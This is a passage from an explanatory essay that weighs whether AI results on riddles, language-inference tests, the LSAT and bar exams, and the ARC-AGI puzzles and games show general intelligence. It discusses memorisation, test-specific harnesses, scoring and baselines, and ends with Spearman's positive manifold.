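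DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, scored 95.8% on the rare dictionary riddles but only 64.9% on the new ones, which it could not have memorised. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.4% and 92.6%. On the dictionary riddles alone, DeepSeek would have ranked slightly ahead of Gemini, even though it was far behind on the new ones. But DeepSeek can't have relied on memory alone, since guessing would give 25% and its score on the new riddles was close to that of native speakers.

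Gemini's steady score makes pure recall very unlikely, and pure recall is one of the main ways a non-general system could have passed. But Hu and colleagues warn that a drop in score gives only a lower bound on memorisation, because a model that has memorised the old riddles and can also solve new ones will show no drop. The students also based most of their riddles on the puns in existing ones, so the new riddles were not wholly unfamiliar. Gemini could still be good at riddles of this type and not at much else.

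Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether models do well on MNLI because they have memorised it or because its questions contain shortcuts. They deleted every noun from the questions, which should make most of them very hard to answer. Yet the models that answered without first reasoning step by step kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance. (A model that scores 90% on the intact questions and 70% without nouns, where guessing gives 33%, has kept about 65%.) On ANLI, a similar benchmark with questions written to fool language models, the same models kept only 14% to 29%.

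Memorisation could have explained this, so the researchers also used 368 new questions based on text that appeared after 1 September 2026. Some were in MNLI's style, and others lacked its best-known cues. All eight language models coped better with missing nouns on the MNLI-style questions, although they could not have seen any of them. When the researchers instead removed everything except nouns and verbs, including words like "not", the advantage reversed in all seven models they tested this way, which suggests that the models were relying on shortcuts rather than memory.

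The models also got 93% to 98% of the intact cue-free questions right, so they apparently did not need the shortcuts that were available to them. The MNLI score did not show this, because a system that relies on the cues and a system that works out the meaning can both do well. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is close to 1. The cue-free questions separate them better, though not perfectly. Two language models wrote the questions, a single volunteer checked most of them, and they may still contain unnoticed cues.

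Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, invented tasks unlike anything in ordinary text to test whether language models only recombine superficial patterns of words. They gave GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 (with and without its step-by-step "thinking" mode) written rules for made-up languages, with no examples of correct output, and ran each model 50 times on each rule. Some tasks required stories made of rare letter pairs, others required sentences with an irrelevant extra verb beside each verb, and others required translations.

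When GPT-4o had to write a story in the invented language, about 57% of the letter pairs in its typical output were rare ones. When the same pairs appeared in the prompt but it had to write an ordinary English story, the figure was 0.2%, so GPT-4o was evidently following the instruction rather than just repeating letter pairs from the prompt.

The hardest translation task had about 17 rules and required an answer in numbers and punctuation that shared no characters with the prompt. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the correct one. The median score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. Yet OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 77.3% and 79.5% on MMLU, a well-known benchmark of academic knowledge and reasoning. Zimmerman and colleagues suspect that such benchmarks lack construct validity, since a model can apparently do well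 on them even if it can't follow the meaning of unfamiliar instructions.

The researchers consider and reject a less damaging explanation, that the invented languages and the benchmarks measure different abilities. It deserves more weight than they give it. An exam in academic subjects can measure academic knowledge well without predicting who can write in a code of digits and commas. The models may also have understood the rules but been unable to produce such strange text, as the researchers acknowledge. And many intelligent people would presumably make many mistakes if they had to apply 17 unfamiliar rules at once. If generally intelligent systems often fail a task like this, a failure hardly lowers the probability of general intelligence. Qwen3's occasional perfect translations are more informative, because it is hard to see how a system could produce them from surface patterns alone.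 But they are evidence that it can follow complicated new rules, which is only a small part of what general intelligence would require.

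## What did passing the LSAT and the bar exam show?

Passing the LSAT and the bar exam showed that language models could follow arguments and apply legal rules well enough to answer exam questions, including ones they had almost certainly never seen. It did not show that they could do a lawyer's work, and later, stronger models still make mistakes on most realistic legal tasks. An exam score is also weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, because the records linking exam scores to later success cover only people.

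### What the LSAT predicts in people

The LSAT has two kinds of multiple-choice question. In logical reasoning questions, the candidate reads a short argument and, for example, identifies an unstated assumption it depends on. Reading comprehension questions test whether the candidate understood a longer passage. The April 2025 test had 50 logical reasoning questions and 27 reading comprehension questions. Scores run from 120 to 180.

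Law schools use LSAT scores to predict applicants' first-year grades. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which produces the test, regularly checks the scores against students' grades. LSAC's *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.42 across 154 law schools, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average was 0.24 for undergraduate grades and 0.50 for the two combined. The LSAT's correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.61 between schools.

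The average correlation of 0.42 probably understates how useful the LSAT is for choosing between applicants. A school only has grades for the students it admitted, and their LSAT scores tend to be similar. Similarly, height may hardly predict who scores most on a professional basketball team, because all the players are tall. LSAC corrects for the narrow range of scores and estimates a correlation of 0.60 among applicants. Even then, LSAT scores account for only about 36% of the variation in first-year grades (0.60 squared).

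The link between LSAT scores and later results looks weaker. AccessLex's *Understanding the Impact of Range Restriction on LSAT Correlation Studies* found that LSAT scores had some relationship to bar exam results at only 5 of 19 law schools. By the second year of study, law school grades were usually more strongly related to bar results than LSAT scores were.

### GPT-4's results in 2023

American law graduates normally have to pass a bar exam before they can practise. Many states have used the Uniform Bar Exam, which is worth 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two longer written tasks based on supplied documents. The most common pass mark is 270.

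OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 298 on the bar exam, at about the 90th percentile of human test-takers, and 163 on the LSAT, at about the 88th. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, reached only about the 10th percentile on the bar exam and the 40th on the LSAT. According to Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a Stanford research centre and the legal technology company Casetext, whose researchers had given GPT-4 the bar exam, called the result "a watershed moment".

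OpenAI also checked whether the test questions were in GPT-4's training data. It found none of the bar exam questions but 39% of the LSAT questions. Yet GPT-4's estimated LSAT score rose from 163 to 169 when OpenAI excluded the questions it had found. The overlap therefore doesn't explain the result, though the training data probably included many similar questions.

### The disputed percentile

GPT-4's bar exam percentile was less reliable than its score. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, points out that the exam has no official percentiles and that OpenAI gave no source for its figure. That figure, the 90th percentile, matches charts from February sittings in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they tend to score lower, so OpenAI had apparently compared GPT-4 with an unusually weak group.

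Martínez estimated where the same score would fall in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows depend on assumptions, including that scores follow a bell curve. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th for the whole exam among people who passed. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam reject Martínez's conclusion.

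These comparisons don't change GPT-4's score of 298, which is comfortably above the usual pass mark. GPT-4 also did far better than GPT-3.5, which Martínez places at the 2nd percentile of first-time test-takers. But the comparisons show that GPT-4 was much better at choosing answers than at writing them, and writing is closer to what lawyers do.

Martínez also tried to reproduce the multiple-choice score. GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, compared with 75.7% originally. More elaborate instructions with worked examples raised this to 79.5%, and simply asking it to answer the question lowered it to 70.9%. The essay score is harder to trust. The original graders were lawyers without training in marking bar exams, and they reported no formal rubric. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland whose marks are unknown.

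### Exam scores since 2025

Models have since earned the maximum LSAT score. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models the April 2025 test, which was released after the developers' stated training data cutoffs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly. GPT-5 missed one, which still converts to the maximum score of 180. The median score among students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174. Kimi's perfect run was partly luck, since it missed one question under a second set of instructions and three under a third.

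To check for memorisation, Ku also gave the models 1,037 questions from older tests, which might have been in their training data. The six large models scored within three percentage points of their results on the new test, and Kimi did slightly worse on the old questions.

Two further results suggest that the reasoning matters. When Ku switched off the step-by-step "thinking" that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 produce before answering, their accuracy on the new test fell from 98.7% to 93.5% and 90.9%, respectively. Two small models trained to imitate the written reasoning of a much larger one got only 56% and 53% right, so learning to produce text that looked like reasoning was not enough to pass the test.

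The most recent American bar exam figures come from Descrybe, a company with a product to sell. Its *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro missed 13 to 23 of 200 multiple-choice questions. That means they got about 88% to 94% right, compared with GPT-4's 76%. The questions came from a published practice exam, so the models may have seen some of them. Of the three models' 52 wrong answers, 49 came with confident, well-organised arguments that gave no hint of a problem.

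Results on written exams in other countries are more mixed. In India, *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average score of the top human candidates on all four multiple-choice exams it took. Five graders also marked each of three written papers, and they gave the human answer the higher mark in 11 of 15 comparisons. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports an average of 25.6 out of 100 for essays by three older models, including GPT-4o. Newer models can do far better. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 out of 100 on 81 German public-law cases in *GPBam* (2026), although the median of the 32 models tested was 30.2.

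### Why the same score means less for a machine

When a law school admits someone with a high LSAT score, it relies on an argument like this:

1. Among past students, those with higher scores tended to get better grades.
2. This applicant is like those students in the ways that matter.
3. Therefore, a high score makes it more likely that this applicant will get good grades.

For people, the second premise is usually true. The LSAT doesn't check whether applicants can remember last week's conversation, keep working on one problem for a month, or tell when they need help. These abilities don't need testing, because people who can follow a difficult argument almost always have them too. A law school can therefore learn a good deal about an applicant from the test's 77 questions.

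For a machine, the second premise needs separate evidence. A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read, which may give it the abilities the exam tests without the others that usually come with them in people. Martínez adds that people take the bar exam from memory, whereas a model that has absorbed so much legal text is in effect taking it with the books open. Even if a person and a model earned the same score fairly, and the exam measured the tested abilities equally well in both, they could differ greatly in what else they can do.

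Ku doesn't discuss this difference. He cites decades of studies linking LSAT scores to law school grades, calls a score of 180 one of the most rigorously validated markers of elite human analytic ability, and concludes that humans are no longer alone in reaching the upper limit of the logical reasoning the test measures. That is fair if it means only that machines can answer LSAT questions as well as the best people. But the studies followed people, so they don't show whether a machine with the same score would do well at law school, let alone at anything else.

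The argument doesn't show that a model with a high score lacks the other abilities, only that somebody has to test for them separately.

### From exam questions to legal work

Several groups have now done this. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 413 research questions written by practising American lawyers. The models could search the web and a database of court decisions. An answer counted as correct only if it cited genuine sources and met every criterion the lawyers had set, which averaged about nine per question. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions correctly. Across all models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most important criteria, such as the central legal conclusion.

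A language model did the grading, so some verdicts will be wrong. In a trial on 341 criteria, however, it agreed with the majority of three lawyers 87.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% for individual lawyers.

Longer tasks are harder still. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, designed a benchmark in which models produce finished legal documents from a folder of files. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results for 44 models on 120 unpublished tasks. In November 2026 the top model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion on 27.1% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of Harvey's benchmark and also penalises invented facts, puts the best model at 13.1%.

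Gemini 4 Argon's results also show that a model can do much better on short questions than on complete tasks. It scored 88.3% on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a collection of short legal reasoning questions, but it gets something wrong in nearly three-quarters of complete tasks.

The models that failed most of these tasks are newer than the ones that scored 180 on the LSAT, so the older models would probably not do better. If general intelligence includes the ability to do a professional's whole job reliably, several systems now do very well on the exams but apparently lack general intelligence, which would lower the likelihood ratio of a pass. Nobody had seen such a system in 2023, so it was reasonable then to treat a pass as stronger evidence than it seems today.

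### What the exam scores got right

The low pass rates make the models sound worse at legal work than they are. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria in Harvey's tasks. On a task with 35 criteria, a model that met each one independently with that probability would meet all of them only about 27% of the time. In legal research, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available marks when Drozdov and colleagues allowed partial credit. The leaderboards rank only models, so they don't show how often a human lawyer would meet every criterion.

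Strict grading still makes sense for some purposes, since one missed exception can reverse a legal conclusion. But it was broadly right to infer from GPT-4's exam results that language models would soon produce useful drafts for a lawyer to check, though wrong to infer that the models would soon work unchecked.

The ability measured by the exams also wasn't confined to systems built for law. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal tasks, the leading general-purpose models did better than most models specialised in law, although many of the specialised ones were older. The best general-purpose model earned about 75% of the marks. This is some evidence that models don't do well on legal questions only because engineers prepared them for legal tests. Yet most of the strong models did better on exam questions than on giving advice, where they had to work out what the client wanted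 and organise the facts themselves.

Large differences in exam scores seem more informative than small ones. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reflected a real improvement, but the top models now score so close together that their ranking may reveal little about how they would perform at work. According to India PR Distribution's *LeXi AI, an Indian legal AI, topped AIBE*, a press release for a competing product, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91 of 95 questions right on India's bar exam and Claude Opus 4.8 got 86. But on the American research questions, Claude gave fully correct answers to 42.9%, compared with 20.8% for a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

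Differences between Indian and American law may explain part of this reversal, but when Drozdov and colleagues tested the models without search tools, Claude's score fell to 8.7% and Gemini's to 6.5%. Most of Claude's advantage therefore came from finding and reading the right sources, which a multiple-choice exam does not test.

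## What did the ARC-AGI results show?

The ARC-AGI results showed that AI systems can now work out the rules of small, unfamiliar puzzles and games, and that the best system needs about as few moves as people do. This is better evidence of general intelligence than the exam results, because ARC-AGI was designed to exclude test-specific methods, though at least the first version did not fully exclude them. The puzzles and games are also much simpler than most of what people learn to do.

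### How a developer can buy skill

Chollet describes a very simple program to show why he distrusts ordinary benchmarks. The program stores situations together with the right response to each. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and gives the same response. It can cope only with situations close to the stored ones, yet it could master any video game as long as its developer could generate unlimited training data. More data would keep raising its skill without making it any better at dealing with something new.

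Built-in knowledge can have the same effect. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on knowledge its engineers had programmed into it. Neither the machine nor what the engineers learned from building it was of much use beyond similar board games.

Chollet's more recent example is OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can often play a new character well on the first try.

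### The definition in detail

Chollet therefore proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. For each task, he imagines the shortest program that performs well enough, which we can call the solution. He then defines three quantities, each as a fraction of the solution's length:

- *Priors* are the part of the solution that the system already contains before it starts practising.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice. If a slow learner needs the same information three times, it counts three times.
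- *Generalisation difficulty* is the part of the solution that would still be missing if we had both the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly in practice. It is zero if doing well in practice is enough for doing well afterwards.

Each task then contributes the following amount to the system's intelligence:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

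The full formula also averages over the courses of practice the system might go through and over all the tasks in a chosen scope. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, and both start with priors of 0.2. The quick learner needs experience of 0.3, so the fraction is 0.4/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.8. The slow learner has to receive the same information three times, so its experience is 0.9 and the fraction is 0.4/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.36.

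Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of the three. In one of Chollet's examples, a program has to label numbers as true or false. During practice, it sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but this rule fails on the next number, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both practice numbers and copied the label of the nearest one would have succeeded. Chollet thinks intelligence is largely a matter of preparing for situations like this, where the simplest rule that fits past data fails on new data.

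Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program for a given task. Chollet hoped that researchers would find usable approximations. He also said his definition of intelligence was not the only correct one, and he made it relative to a scope of tasks. For human-like intelligence, that scope would be the tasks that matter to people.

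### A puzzle worked through

ARC-AGI was Chollet's attempt to turn the theory into a test. The original version had 1,000 puzzles, of which 200 were secret. He limited the prior knowledge needed to "core knowledge", the small stock of basic ideas that some psychologists think people are born with. He limited experience by giving about three worked examples per puzzle. He gave every puzzle its own rule so that memorised solutions would be useless, and he wrote most of the puzzles by hand because developers could have reverse-engineered a program that generated them.

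In one of his puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue object until they touch. Here is a simplified version with a single row of cells, where R is red, B is blue and the dots are empty:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | R · · · B · | · · · R B · |
| Second example | · · B · · R | · · B R · · |
| Test | R · · · · B | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be "move red three cells to the right". The second example rules this out, because red moves two cells to the left. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits both, so the answer to the test is · · · · R B. The solver has to produce the whole grid, and one wrong cell counts as a failure. Most people find the rule quickly because they readily see the coloured cells as objects, with one moving towards the other.

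The score on the original test is the share of puzzles solved, which measures skill, but Chollet's theory is about how efficiently a system learns. A high score indicates efficient learning only if the system had little relevant knowledge and practice beforehand, and the test provides no way to check this for a model trained on much of the internet. Chollet acknowledged that he had not measured the puzzles' generalisation difficulty or shown that success on them predicted success at anything else.

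### o3 and the first version

Progress was slow at first. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) reports that the best entry in a 2020 competition solved 21% of the secret puzzles, and the best in 2022 and 2023 solved 30%. The winner in 2024 reached 53.5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a separate set of 100 puzzles of similar difficulty.

The run cost an estimated $346,000, or $3,460 per puzzle. A cheaper run, at about $20 per puzzle, scored 75.7%. Chollet said o3 was expensive to run because it had to search an enormous number of possible solutions. He called the result a genuine breakthrough, but also said that ARC-AGI was not an acid test for AGI.

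Pfister and Jud, who work at the Swiss institute that hosted the 2022 and 2023 competitions, argue that this search is the reason o3's score was not a sign of intelligence:

1. A small set of basic operations, such as moving, mirroring and recolouring, is enough to describe every ARC-AGI rule.
2. A solver can check any combination of operations against the worked examples before it submits an answer.
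3. A system with enough computing power can therefore pass by trying combinations until one fits.
4. Most problems outside the test do not come with a list of operations or allow free trials.
5. Therefore, passing in this way is no basis for AGI.

Mistakes in real problems can have consequences. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver who tries the wrong manoeuvre may crash. In many real problems, people also have to decide how to represent the situation before they can look for a solution. ARC-AGI supplies the representation, because every puzzle requires finding a rule that turns one grid into another.

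The test does have this limit, but the search is harder than the argument suggests. A rule that fits all the examples can still be wrong. If both examples in the puzzle above had shown red moving three cells, "move three cells towards blue" would have fit them but failed the test. Chollet warned in 2019 that choosing the simplest program that fits the examples would probably not work well. The solver also needs to judge which rules are plausible, and the test is largely meant to measure this. Pfister and Jud inferred o3's method from Chollet's remark and the cost, without inspecting the model.

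The cost soon fell. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for about 49 cents per puzzle. It puts o3's cost for the same score at $200 per puzzle, ten times Pfister and Jud's figure. Even by their lower estimate, the price fell about fortyfold in less than a year. Later models evidently did not need to search as much as o3 did, but we can't tell from the price whether they had become better at finding rules in general or had trained on more puzzles like these.

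Training on such puzzles can help a system score highly. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while large language models have billions or more. The company's engineers designed it around the puzzles' two-dimensional grids and trained it only on ARC data. Training and testing took just over four hours on one chip, and the model solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles.

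The company reported this result itself, using public puzzles, so it isn't strictly comparable with o3's. But the model can only work with coloured grids and can't hold a conversation. A system without general intelligence can therefore do well on the first version of ARC-AGI, which limits how much a pass can raise the probability of general intelligence. o3 may have passed in a different way, since it could also write programs and answer questions in many subjects.

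### How much a pass was supposed to mean

In January 2025, just after o3's result, Chollet said that passing the first version of ARC-AGI showed only some fluid intelligence. In the same statement, which Willison reproduced, he called it the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible and said that failing it meant a near-total inability to adapt to unfamiliar situations. In terms of Bayes' rule, he was describing a test that general systems almost never fail but many weaker systems pass.

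He had expected more in 2019, when he suggested that a system with human-level performance on ARC could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations, including tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence. He thought the range of problems it could handle would be close to the human range. One of his reasons was that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict their success at other mental tasks. But that evidence comes from people, as it does in the LSAT studies, and the Cognizant model shows how badly the inference can fail for a machine.

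Chollet had labelled these claims "highly speculative" and said that they might prove entirely wrong if the test turned out to have unintelligent shortcuts. He compared them to the hope in the 1970s that a chess-playing machine would need most of the abilities involved in human thought. In 2025, after a machine had passed the test, he lowered his estimate of what a pass would show. Given his earlier caveats, this didn't break a promise, but critics of the test can fairly point out the timing. The lower estimate is still better supported than the earlier one.

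### The second version

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the grids but used more complex rules. The best scores rose from about 3% in 2025 to over 90% in 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. Competitors had a tight limit on computing. ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model without that limit, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle by the end of 2025.

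Chollet and colleagues call the year's main technique the "refinement loop". For each puzzle, the system writes a candidate program, tests it, uses the result to improve the program, and repeats. This is close to the trial and error that Pfister and Jud complained about, although each attempt now builds on the last. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* credits much of the progress on the first two versions to software that runs such loops around the models, and notes that commercial programming tools now use it too. Programmers can also run their code to see whether it works, so trying answers without penalty is less peculiar to ARC-AGI than Pfister and Jud suggest.

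The second version was also harder to pass with a narrow system. Cognizant's small model solved 76% of the first version's public puzzles but only about 17% of the second's. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that fit the examples, using hand-written pattern detectors, and costs a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. It solved 13.33%, which Case and Danger consider a sign of "non-trivial fluid intelligence". A sceptic could answer that if such a simple program has some fluid intelligence, then having some is little evidence of general intelligence.

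For a while, the second version separated large general-purpose models from cheap specialised ones much better than the first had. But its puzzles still came with worked examples and a clear goal, so solvers never had to work out the goal themselves.

### Games scored by the number of actions

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) removed that help. In each of its games, the player sees only a grid and a few possible actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People solved all 135 games in the March 2026 release without any instructions.

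This design answers part of Pfister and Jud's criticism. The player must now form its own picture of the problem, and trying things out is no longer free, because the score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level, it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 100%. If the human needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1%. With 20 actions it would get 25%, and with 5 it would get 100%, since there is no bonus for beating the human. Later levels count for more. Only actions in the game count, so a model may think for as long as it likes between moves.

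The rule brings the score closer to Chollet's definition, because the number of actions roughly measures how much experience the system needs during the game. But the score leaves out what Chollet calls priors, which here include whatever the model learned in training, perhaps from thousands of other games.

The scoring formula also makes the human comparison easy to misread. The Decoder explains that the human figure in the formula originally came from the second-best of ten first-time players. Most people would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. When headlines set "humans 100%" against an AI score, the 100% is the share of games that people can solve, while the AI score measures how efficiently the AI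 plays.

By September, ARC Prize was describing the human baseline in terms of the median player, an easier standard to meet than the second-best player. If the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player needs 15, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% against the second-best player and 56% against the median. If ARC Prize also changed the baseline in the scoring formula, part of any rise in scores since March would come from that change. The change could not explain a rise from under 1% to over 60%, however, because the earlier models failed nearly all the levels.

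At the launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, and Grok 4.20 scored zero. Two newer models scored 0.43% and 0.18% that spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The developers of the launch models had mostly finished their work before the full set of games existed, so nobody had prepared those models for it. They did very badly, at a time when similar models were getting nearly everything right on law exams.

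### A harness built for one game

Before the launch, researchers working with Duke University tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness made by hand for a game they knew. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

This is an unusually clear case of a test-specific method. The model was the same both times, so the high score must have come largely from people who had studied the first game and built their understanding into the software. The model did so well on the familiar game that it could evidently read the grids and send valid moves, so its low scores came from lacking a way to work out a new game.

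For this reason, ARC Prize gave every model on its main leaderboard the same plain harness and the same instructions. Chollet defended the policy by saying that ordinary people need no special preparation for the games, so a machine with general intelligence shouldn't either. Developers could submit results with their own harnesses to a separate leaderboard, but ARC Prize warned against reading those results as progress towards AGI.

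### Why Astra has two scores

OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the plain harness was not neutral. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, although it had finished a Pokémon game and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI found two causes. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to reconstruct its plan from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also discarded the oldest part of the record when it grew beyond 175,000 characters.

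OpenAI changed both settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and the software summarised the record when it grew too long. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text. Neither setting gives Sol any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products.

ARC Prize responded in September by testing GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which passes on only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long records. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

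The rest of the results support OpenAI's explanation. With the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 98% at both settings. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra with the adapter still reached 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. Astra apparently needed the extra reasoning mainly to recover information lost under the Standard harness.

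Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two conditions. OpenAI's own estimate for Sol with the better harness was about 30%, as a forum commenter called intenex noted. The proper comparisons run along the columns of this table:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness with retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

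Astra is far ahead in both columns, so the harness doesn't explain away the improvement, although the title of Constantin's article might suggest that it does. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because all of them play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The objection to the Duke harness doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, because its memory works the same way in every game and so can't supply the solution to any particular one.

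Astra's score of 62.7% may understate how much it understood, because a player that finished every level but took about 26% more actions than the human baseline would get the same score.

### What a near-perfect score shows

ARC Prize concluded that Astra could build a working model of an unfamiliar environment and reach a goal without instructions, which is what the third version was designed to test. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a step change in what leading models can do.

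ARC Prize also looked at how Astra played. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning its moves. Chollet had predicted in 2019 that a successful solver would need a special language for describing the puzzles, but he expected researchers to write it. Astra's notes may not accurately describe how it chose its moves, but they are hard to explain if it was replaying memorised solutions, and they partly answer Roitblat's question about how a system arrives at its answers. ARC Prize also saw no sign that Astra had tried to break out of the test environment.

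OpenAI could have prepared Astra for this test specifically. Astra came out six months after the games did, unlike the models tested at the launch, and 25 of the games were public. OpenAI had studied the benchmark closely enough to publish an analysis of it. Developers can also generate practice material, as Pfister and Jud report some competitors did for the first version. If OpenAI trained Astra on many small games with hidden rules, its score would be weaker evidence that it can learn other kinds of things. The score would still be evidence that Astra can learn new games of this kind, since the official score came from games outside the public set.

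The foundation's president and founders did not claim more than this. Constantin reports that Mike Knoop, who started ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can learn, and games with fixed rules and a definite end involve few of them. People learning to run a business or bring up a child get late and ambiguous feedback, and often have to decide for themselves what counts as success.

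Chollet argued in March that if AGI is possible, an AGI system will eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, because ordinary people can. By that reasoning, solving its games is necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

### Refining the test or moving the target

ARC Prize has replaced its test twice after machines caught up with it, and it plans to replace it again. The next version may cover open-ended innovation or self-improving AI systems. People who think critics of AI always find a new reason not to call it intelligent see this as another example.

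The foundation defends the new versions by saying that each tests something the previous one left out. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of passive fluid intelligence, and the third as a test of adapting to new environments. Chollet's 2019 paper supports this defence at least in part, because it already listed the fixed, all-or-nothing format as a weakness. He suggested letting solvers interact with each task and scoring them by how much feedback they needed, and ARC-AGI-3 does very nearly this. He proposed it five years before any machine did well on the original test, so it can't have been invented to discount o3's success.

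How the foundation chooses its tasks is a better reason for suspicion. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, based on an interview with two members of the team, presents the games as a way to show that AI systems aren't yet as smart as people. A designer with that aim will look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models. This is a good way to discover what the models lack, but it makes very low scores at launch almost inevitable, so those scores reveal little about how far the models are from general intelligence. Anyone who took the scores of under 1% in March as a measure of that distance would have been surprised by September.

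Replacing the test doesn't weaken Astra's result as evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games. The complaint about moving targets applies only to someone who claimed that passing would prove general intelligence and then took it back. Chollet came close to making that claim about the first version, with heavy qualifications. Before any model had scored even 1% on the third version, ARC Prize said that passing it would not prove general intelligence.

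## Does a high score on one test predict high scores on others?

A high score on one test usually predicts high scores on others, among both people and language models. This is the strongest reason to think that a narrow test can be evidence of general ability. But researchers have shown it only for certain kinds of tests and systems, and it helps predict which models will do better than others without establishing how broad any one model's abilities are.

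### Spearman and the indifference of the indicator

Spearman described this pattern in 1904, and psychologists call it the positive manifold because all the correlations between the tests are positive. Among the schoolchildren he studied, those who were better at telling musical pitches apart also tended to get better marks in classics. Ilić and Gignac (2024) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that the average correlation between mental tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50.

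Spearman thought that each score depends partly on the common factor, *g*, and partly on an ability specific to that test. If he was right, almost any mental task measures *g* to some degree. A task is a good measure if people's scores on it depend strongly on *g*, whatever its subject. Spearman later called this principle the indifference of the indicator.

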